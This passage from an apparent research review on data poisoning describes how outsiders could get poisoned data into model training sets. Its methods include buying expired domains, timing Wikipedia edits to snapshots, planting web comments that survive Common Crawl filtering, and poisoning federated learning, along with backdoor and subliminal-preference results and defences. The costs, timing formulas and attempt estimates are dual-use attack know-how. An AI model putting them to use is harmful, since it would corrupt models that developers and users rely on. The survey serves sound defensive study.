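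Outsiders cannot afford to train frontier models to settle these points. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which still work after the final training stage.

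## From a web page to a training set: measurements of access and filtering

The training experiments don't show whether an outsider could get poisoned data into the training set. Hundreds of papers had assumed that attackers could do this before Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found one weakness in datasets that consist of web addresses and another in datasets built from scheduled copies of a website.

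### Buying expired domain names

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because distributing the images themselves would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. People who train on such a dataset download the images from the listed addresses, sometimes years after the list was published.

The list of addresses stays the same, but the content at an address can change. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different data.

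The researchers examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. They used two data centres to look up every domain name in the datasets in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a name as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired names were for sale. The table covers six of the ten datasets, and the figures in its last column are lower limits.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
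|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones could be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

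The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for images in the dataset. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

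Since the captions are fixed, the attacker has to find addresses whose captions already contain the right words. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made it misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker's class 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as sexual content more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure comes from only one model and ten target classes, but the experiment is unusual because it changed only images that a real attacker could have replaced by buying the domains.

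The proposed defence uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each image that changes if the image changes at all. The maintainer publishes the hashes with the list, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match its hash. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers began publishing image hashes for six of the ten datasets. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

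Hashes protect a dataset's users only if they check them when downloading the images. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them. Checking can also reject harmless images, because changes such as resizing alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the images still available. COYO-700M uses a more tolerant kind of hash that ignores small edits, but an attacker can design an image that passes the check. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no image hashes.

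### Timing edits to Wikipedia snapshots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes. These corrections protect readers better than they protect training data. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. A malicious edit that is on a page when it is captured stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later.

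An attacker therefore needs to know when the capture will happen. At the time of the study, the snapshot of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles side by side, each in order of article number and at a steady pace. An article's turn came at roughly the same interval after the start each time:

> predicted capture = start of this snapshot + (last capture of the article − start of the last snapshot)

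Suppose a snapshot starts at noon, and last time the program reached a certain article six hours after the start. The attacker would expect the program to reach the article at about 6 p.m. and would make the edit shortly before then, so that the snapshot captures it before volunteers can undo it.

Wikipedia did not publish the capture time of each article, so Carlini and colleagues inferred it from which edits appeared in earlier snapshots. They concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of an article's capture. In 18 months of editing records, about 32% of reversals took longer than an hour. Using the full distribution of reversal times and assuming optimal timing, they estimated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles would have entered the snapshot.

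The estimate rests entirely on past records because the researchers made no edits themselves. It is cautious about timing and allows only one attempt per article, but it leaves out the blocks and rate limits that would stop someone from editing hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article gets into the dataset. That chance may be all that matters to an attacker targeting a few obscure articles.

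Of 35 other Wikipedia language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so their capture times are easier to predict. Training sets for several languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Because volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of the articles from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before release. The researchers estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

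Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. The foundation has since changed its snapshots, though for other reasons. It stopped the mid-month run in January 2026, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, its engineers' public tracker. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two. The new exports replacing some of the old files draw on a table of current page text that Wikimedia updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). Whether this makes the attack harder depends on how predictably the daily update reaches each page.

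The change may also miss the data that matters most for training, because the file of current articles without discussion pages or edit history stays on the old system. Each new export comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) introduced so that users can check that their downloads arrived intact. But the hash will still match if a malicious edit was already in the text when Wikimedia made the file.

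### The chance that a planted comment reaches the training set

Both attacks rely on knowing the source in advance. Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, where an outsider can't be sure which pages a developer will keep. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated an inclusion probability, the chance that an item an attacker tries to plant ends up in the final training set. Their attacker posts comments on other people's web pages. The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each of which applies only to the pages that passed the step before:

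> P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

1. **Access.** The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 for signs of known comment systems. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.
2. **Extraction.** On copies of such pages, they replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. A standard program then extracted the text, and 71.9% of the planted comments were still there.
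3. **Filtering.** They ran the extracted pages through the filters of Dolma 3, the open corpus. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together they kept 5.5%.

An attempt on a random page has a 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013 chance of success, or about one in 744. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor. To get that many planted comments into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages.

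That number of attempts yields 250 inclusions on average, so about half the time the attacker would get fewer. If every attempt were independent, about 206,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least 250. But pages on the same site tend to pass or fail together, which makes the outcome less certain.

Most of the pages that the filters removed would have been removed without the planted comments. Filters score whole pages, so a page in Portuguese fails the English filter regardless of its comments. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival did not improve significantly.

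An attacker gains much more by choosing pages well. On pages already known to carry comments, the inclusion probability is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 attempts. The Dolma 3 filters are public, so an attacker could also test pages beforehand and post only on those that pass. That would reduce the number of attempts further, if the crawler returned after the comment appeared.

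The attack would also be harder than the estimate suggests because the 3.4% counts all pages that display comments, whether or not a stranger could post one. In a related count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they survived extraction and filtering at the same rate, the attacker would have to try about 820,000 random pages instead of 186,000.

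The simulation also bypassed moderation, because the planted text replaced comments that site owners had already allowed. Graf and colleagues checked that automated posting works on their own installations of WordPress, which runs 85% of the pages with comments. But a test installation has no owner who deletes spam, and a real site may block automated posting in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't show.

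Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but this comparison holds only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl.

They also suggest defences at each step. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast anyone can post. Developers could strip comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the main text, although stripping them all would also remove useful discussions. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

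### Advertisements fail at the extraction step

Advertisers can also pay a network to place text on a huge number of pages they don't own, which seems to give them better access than comments do. However, Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the crawl data. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the networks fill them by script when a visitor opens the page, and Common Crawl does not run scripts.

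Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages again in an automated browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, whose content does not become part of the page's own text. About 6% of the slots had text directly on the page. The researchers inspected this text and found only topic links generated by Google and stray program code, none of it from advertisers.

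The attack fails because advertising networks isolate their material, though no one designed that isolation to protect AI developers. The result covers only automated advertising. Sponsored articles are part of a page's normal text, but the site owner usually approves them.

### Why 250 comments may not make a backdoor

The figure of 186,000 pages combines an inclusion probability from one experiment with a poison count from another, and the two experiments used different poison. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of random tokens. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens of fluent English, so 250 comments contain roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in their 250 documents.

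If the attack's success depends on the amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set and have to try about 6.2 million random pages. If it depends on the number of separate documents, 250 short ones might be enough. Souly and colleagues did not test gibberish poison this short, so either could be true.

The 5.5% survival rate applies to pages with fluent questions and answers, and the filters might also treat gibberish differently. A page with hundreds of random tokens could fail the language filter or the rules on symbols and repetition, but the inclusion estimate did not test this.

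The kinds of poison differ much more if the developer has a language model rewrite the pages before training. Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters and inserted the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiments. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | Pages | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
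| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating the preceding instructions after a trigger | 310 | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

The rewriting model removed text that looked like noise and kept the apparent information. In the third row, the harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but usually without the trigger, so the resulting training text would contain harmful material with no backdoor attached.

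The triggers in this test were meaningless strings of letters. An ordinary phrase, or a file path like those that worked well in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, might survive rewriting more often. Rewriting also protects a model only if the developer discards the original page, because keeping both versions leaves the poison in the training set.

The next table shows how the number of attempts needed for 250 inclusions varies with these conditions. Each row starts from the figures that Graf and colleagues measured. The last row assumes that gibberish would pass the filters as often as fluent comments, which probably favours the attacker.

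| Condition | Inclusion probability | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|
| Pages known to carry comments | 4.0% | 6,300 |
| Random pages | 0.13% | 186,000 |
| Random pages, with rewriting, planted claim | 0.09% | 285,000 |
| Random pages, posting only where no account is needed | 0.03% | 820,000 |
| Random pages, with rewriting, gibberish | 0.0016% | 15.5 million |

Planted claims get through most easily, but there is no evidence that 250 of them would change a model. The training runs by Graf and colleagues are a fairer comparison because they used the same kind of text as the inclusion estimate. Their lowest dose for the largest model was 520,000 tokens, which left a shift of 2.3 percentage points after fine-tuning. That dose is about 10,400 comments. To get them into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 7.7 million random pages, or about 260,000 pages known to carry comments.

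Even this match is for a corpus of 52 billion tokens. If the effect of planted claims depends on their share of the data, a corpus of 5 trillion tokens would need nearly 100 times as many; if it depends on their number, the figure would stay the same. The estimates therefore show that comments can reach a training set and that an attacker with automated tools could place some, but not what it would take to change a production model.

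### What curation filters respond to

A filter could in principle stop poison by detecting that it is false or faulty. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested whether public pipelines do this. It used output from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI run to feed crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 documents by hand and found at least one false statement, misused function or logical error in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text.

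They then ran about 1,000 pieces of code through the filters of StarCoder2, an open family of programming models. The filters kept 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of ordinary code taken straight from GitHub. In the hand-checked sample, 65.2% of the code that survived was defective, almost the same as before filtering. A computer could parse nearly all of it, and the filters did not check for faults beyond syntax errors. The test assumes that the code is already in public repositories, because StarCoder2's training data comes from there rather than from web pages.

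The results for text varied greatly. The table gives the percentage of documents kept by each of three pipelines, which are named after the public training sets they produced.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |

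The 0.1% survival rate in the last column is little evidence that DCLM-baseline detects the poison or can tell true text from false, because the pipeline discards nearly everything, including 98.8% of text that FineWeb had accepted. When the researchers applied only the pipeline's quality classifier, it accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of genuine English web pages.

FineWeb's 13.0% has a similar explanation. Most of the rejected text broke a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. Poison Fountain imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed an even larger share of real technical documentation. In two of the pipelines, a smaller share of the unfiltered pages passed than of the poison, mainly because only 28.1% of those pages were in English.

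An experiment with nonsense text isolates the effect of formatting on filtering. The researchers generated pages with a simple program that strings words together according to which tend to follow one another, so the sentences look normal but mean nothing. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% when paragraphs had no punctuation at the end and 0.3% when paragraphs were shorter, although the text was equally meaningless in all three versions.

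The researchers also filtered three published sets of poison already shown to affect models, along with the clean originals. The sets targeted film-review classifiers, code completion and chat models. The survival rates of poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. A perplexity filter caught some of the odd trigger words in the film reviews, but none of the three text pipelines uses one.

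Checking whether a document is correct is harder than checking its form. Six language models, given the same instructions as the human annotators, agreed with them only weakly to moderately on which Poison Fountain documents were defective. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human annotators scored 0.92 among themselves. A developer would also have to run such a check on billions of documents. For code, a partial check that takes less computation is to confirm that the functions a program calls exist, but this misses logic errors.

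All these filtering results come from public pipelines. Graf and colleagues tested one and the CISPA researchers tested four, and neither group had access to a company's private system. A commercial developer may use stricter filters, pay for licensed text or reject sites with open comment forms, or it may use roughly the same filters as the open projects. Survival of the same text ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three public pipelines, so none of these rates can be used as an estimate for a private one.

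### Poisoned data with no visible fault

Even a filter that checked every fact would miss poison that contains no false statements. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a hidden instruction to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer in which they could detect a reference to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including models from different developers.

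The researchers applied 11 defences to the data, and none reliably stopped the effect. One defence, a language model given the target and the poisoning method, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. After training on the data about the United Kingdom with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named that country as its favourite in 50% of test questions. The figure was 56% after the language-model filter and 44% after another model paraphrased every answer. The most successful defence, a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, eliminated the preference for one of four targets.

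This attack requires far more access than posting a web comment. In most of the tests, every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this attack, unlike the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. The realistic attacker is someone who supplies a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, and for that case Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where the data came from and testing the finished model. Asking the model directly about its preferences exposed the simple version of the attack every time, but it also raised a false alarm in 30% of tests on a clean model. It was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

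## Practitioner surveys and simulations with production settings

Researchers can measure how easily someone could alter Wikipedia or a web crawl, but they can't do the same for the private datasets that most companies train on. Several groups have instead asked the people who build AI systems what they worry about, which attacks they have seen and where their data come from.

### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

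Cinà and colleagues call poisoning the largest concern of companies that use machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is an early source for this view. The researchers interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, went through a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (copying a model by querying it), and four chose backdoors, which were listed separately. The published counts for all attacks add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one.

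The interviewers asked how much harm an attack would do, not how likely one was. One security analyst told them that the main threats were phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic. The sample also leaned towards people whose jobs involve security. Of the 28 organisations, 22 were in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, and none was a startup.

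*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about actual incidents as well as fears. Twenty-four of them (17%) said that someone had circumvented their AI system. From their descriptions, the researchers classified only five of these incidents as attacks on machine learning, two of which were poisoning. Six were data breaches, four were other security incidents such as the theft of computing power, and nine were too vague to classify. In one poisoning case, workers who labelled training data for a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

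Two of the 139 respondents (1.4%) reported poisoning cases. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 5%.

A survey for ISMS.online's *The State of Information Security Report 2025* (2025) produced a much higher figure. The company, also called IO, announced that 26% of organisations in the UK and US had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year, based on answers from 3,001 security managers in a survey it commissioned from the market researcher Censuswide. The two surveys differ in year, population and wording, so the gap doesn't show that attacks became 18 times as common. Much of the gap could come from how answers were classified. In the 2022 survey, only two of the 24 people who reported an attack described poisoning, so counting every "yes" would have produced a far higher rate. IO also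 sells a security and compliance platform, so it benefits from concern about such attacks.

Surveys can also miss attacks, because nobody reports a backdoor that nobody has noticed. The true frequency could be above or below either figure.

Self-selection also makes the figures on practitioners' concern hard to interpret. For the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a software toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined, saying that they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or found it irrelevant to their work. Among those who answered, people who knew about attacks on machine learning were significantly more worried about them. The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training.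 Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

Newer academic evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). Concern was associated with an education in security but not in machine learning. This fits the earlier pattern, but the sample is too small to establish much.

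### How much training data an outsider could change

Asking practitioners where their data comes from is more useful than asking what they fear, because they know the answer from their daily work. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, the access an attacker needs to plant a backdoor and then trigger it.

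A company can restrict access to its training dataset and still include material from the web. Among respondents whose training data were inaccessible, 47.1% used no data from public sources, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from them.

The researchers compared these answers with the assumptions in the papers that Cinà and colleagues reviewed and in one other paper. The table shows how much of the training data those papers assumed an attacker could alter, and what share of respondents took that much of their data from public sources. Two percentages are upper limits because the answer options didn't match the ranges. Some respondents (20.7%) skipped the question.

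| Share of training data | Papers on general damage | Papers on backdoors | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

Two thirds of the papers (33 of 49) assumed a share of 10% to 30%, the least common range among respondents. The mismatch is probably larger than the table shows, because the share of data from public sources is an upper limit on what one attacker could change through those sources. An attacker is unlikely to control all the public sources that a company uses.

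However, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, so a poisoned model could affect them even if their own data were clean. The criticism also applies less to recent work on language models, such as the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, which assumed a far smaller share of poisoned data than most of the papers in the table.

Grosse and colleagues asked about "access", which may mean only that outsiders can read the data, not that they can change it. They also asked how easily practitioners could judge the quality of their data, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were unusable. Most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and over half used inputs, such as rows in a table, with no more than about 1,000 features. The survey therefore describes ordinary company models in 2023 better than it describes the training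 of large language models.

### Two ways to poison a model that trains on many devices

Knowing what attackers can reach makes it possible to run experiments with realistic limits. The most thorough attempt concerns federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Google uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri. One round of training works like this:

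1. A central server picks n of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model for a short time on its own data.
3. Each device sends back an update, Δ, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The data stay on the device.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

> new θ = θ + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

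θ is the shared model's parameters, and η is the server's learning rate.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data on a device, for example by giving handwritten letters the wrong labels. The device's software then trains on that data as usual and sends a harmful update. An attacker who breaks into the software can instead send any numbers as the update, which is a form of model poisoning. Altered updates are much more powerful, because an attacker can multiply one by an enormous number and ruin the average, but they require deeper control of every device involved.

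Norm-bounding is a simple defence against oversized updates. The server sets a maximum length, τ, and shrinks any longer update to that length before averaging. With 50 devices in a round, one attacker can contribute at most τ/50 to the average.

### What happened with production values

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the conditions in earlier experiments on poisoning that causes general damage in federated learning with those in systems that run on phones. They took the values for production systems from surveys of the field and discussions among experts.

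| Setting | Production values | Earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Total devices | Thousands to 10 billion | 50–100 |
| Devices picked per round | A small fraction | All |
| Compromised devices, altered data | At most 0.1% | – |
| Compromised devices, altered updates | At most 0.01% | 20–50% |

Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its devices would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 for a cheap device, before paying engineers to keep the malicious software working. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone with that many phones could make more money from stolen logins or advertising fraud. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are still based on judgement rather than measurements of real attackers, and two of the four researchers worked at Google.

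The chance that a compromised device takes part in a round depends as much on the number of devices picked as on the share compromised. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of a service's million devices (0.1%), and the server picks 50 at random each round. The chance that none of the 50 is compromised is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, so a compromised device takes part in only about one round in 20. The next table gives the chance that at least one compromised device takes part in a round.

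| Share compromised | 50 devices per round | 5,000 devices per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 39% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated such attacks on three tasks, with 25 or 50 devices per round. They altered the data by flipping labels, and the updates by training the model in the wrong direction and enlarging the result. The table shows the shared model's accuracy, in per cent, when the server simply averaged the updates.

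| Task | Devices | No attack | 0.1% of devices, altered data | 0.01% of devices, altered updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Earlier papers had argued that a single compromised device could stop a model from learning under plain averaging, so these losses look small. But some of the numbers are doubtful. The paper gives the losses on handwriting as 2 points for altered data and 10 for altered updates in one place, but as about 5 and 2 elsewhere. The other tasks had only 1,000 or 5,000 devices, and 0.01% of either is less than one device, so only the handwriting task had enough devices to represent that share.

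There are two further reasons to doubt that plain averaging is safe. First, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured each model by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model that learned well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still score well. Second, they acknowledge that under plain averaging, one altered update is enough to prevent further learning, and that the attack is stronger when each round includes more devices. They note that production systems may use up to 5,000 devices per round. At that size, with 0.01% of devices compromised, an altered update would probably arrive within the first few rounds, before the model had learned much.

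The evidence for simple defences is better. With norm-bounding, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point at production shares of compromised devices, and in most tests even when 1% of devices were compromised. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending altered updates, accuracy fell by less than five points. More elaborate defences did no better at production shares. One of them, Multi-Krum, compares every pair of updates, so going from 50 devices to 5,000 requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

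Shejwalkar and colleagues also recommend limiting how much data each device can use. In their main tests of altered data on the handwriting and photograph tasks, a compromised device had about 1,000 times as many examples as an honest one, although they consider 100 times the realistic maximum. In a separate test, they varied the amount from 1 to 10,000 times, and the damage rose only slightly. They call the damage on those two tasks negligible when up to 1% of devices are compromised and each has up to 1,000 times the honest amount, even under plain averaging. But they also report losses of 1.5 to 5 points with 0.1% of devices compromised and the same amount of poison. These results are hard to reconcile, so the benefit of a limit is uncertain.

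Some federated systems connect up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, instead of phones. In simulations of these systems, poisoned records from a small share of the organisations' customers had almost no effect. Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test altered updates in this setting because they considered it unlikely that an attacker would control a bank's training software for long. Contracts and professional maintenance make such a takeover harder, but the researchers didn't measure how likely it is.

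### Backdoors on rare inputs and attacks that plan ahead

All these experiments tested general damage, which Shejwalkar and colleagues chose because it affects every user and a provider may not notice a loss of a few points. They also acknowledge that flipping labels, which did little general damage in their tests, can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences.

One reason backdoors in federated learning can last is that they target rare inputs. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced backdoors of this kind. For example, an attacker might teach a model that positive tweets mentioning the film director Yorgos Lanthimos are negative. Few honest users have such tweets, so their updates seldom correct the error. Another attack, Neurotoxin, gets a similar effect by modifying only the parameters that honest users' updates rarely change.

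Most attackers choose the update that works best immediately, and honest users then overwrite it. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) instead had the attacker simulate the next few rounds, using the attacker's own data to imitate other users, and adjust the malicious update so that the backdoor would still work afterwards. The server used norm-bounding throughout, and 100 of the 20,000 contributions were malicious, all at random points in the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an earlier method.

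The experiment by Wen and colleagues is good evidence that norm-bounding doesn't stop backdoors, but the attacker had more opportunities than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The malicious share was 0.5% of all contributions, 50 times their limit for altered updates, and it was higher during the first 500 rounds. The simulated services had between 100 and 2,000 users. Wen and colleagues also report that the attack did not break other defences, but those may take too many resources for a large service to run, which is why norm-bounding matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that working applications used only plain averaging, while Wen and colleagues describe norm-bounding as widely adopted in industry.

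### Uneven data and inconsistent tests

People type different things on their phones, so honest updates can differ greatly. This is a problem for defences that reject unusual updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10, with the photographs divided unevenly between devices. Plain averaging and norm-bounding both gave 86.6% accuracy, while Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, gave 46.9%. A company would be unlikely to accept that loss to prevent an attack that might never happen.

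Dividing data unevenly among users can also make an attack harder. When Wen and colleagues let the attacker take part in 30 consecutive rounds on CIFAR-10, the backdoor afterwards worked 78% of the time with evenly divided data and 68% with unevenly divided data. This may be because the attacker's own pictures were less useful for predicting what other users would do when the data was uneven.

A fair comparison therefore has to vary the data as well as the attack. In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers usually test a new defence against a few attacks, under conditions of their own choosing. Many also test defences against altered updates and altered data separately, although a real server has to withstand both. Their benchmark, FLPoison, runs 15 attacks and 17 defences with the same code, under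 three training algorithms and several degrees of unevenness in the data.

Some attacks in their catalogue depend on differences between honest users. In the mimic attack, compromised devices copy one honest user's update, which gives that user too much influence and others too little. A server can't reject the copies as abnormal, because they match a legitimate update. Several other attacks require the attacker to see honest users' updates before sending a malicious one. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an attacker sees only the data on compromised devices, so results for those attacks need the same scrutiny as results based on an attacker controlling 25% of all phones.

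### Whether the result applies to other kinds of training

The reassuring result depends on features of federated learning that most other training lacks. The server picks devices at random, so an attacker can't decide when to take part. Norm-bounding limits each device's influence in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the service blocks fake accounts.

Training a language model on a web crawl provides none of these protections by default. Every document that passes filtering enters the training set, and the training algorithm doesn't limit the combined influence of one author's documents. Fake sources are also cheap. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 could buy control of 0.01% of the images in a large dataset, while the same share of Gboard's phones would cost millions.

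The result also applies mainly to attacks meant to cause general damage. Such damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a small share should do little harm in centralised training too. Backdoors may not follow that rule, and the evidence on them is much less reassuring even in federated learning. A developer worried about a planted trigger can't rely on the finding that accuracy barely falls.

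The result applies best to systems that learn from many users' reports, such as a spam filter. If the operator limits how many reports each account can contribute, an attacker who wants to make the filter useless needs many accounts. The protection this gives depends on the price of an account, which an operator can estimate more easily than the attacker's skill.

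## Experiments in separate application areas

Each application area has its own sources of data and its own rules about what counts as a usable example. Poisoning experiments in five areas show how much these differences matter. For example, an attacker has to pay for phones to poison a phone keyboard, but not to corrupt a medical chatbot or a virus scanner.

### Medical text

Medical language models learn from different kinds of text. BioBERT trained on biomedical articles and GatorTron on de-identified clinical records, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. Outsiders can plant text in training data drawn from the general web much more easily than in hospital records.

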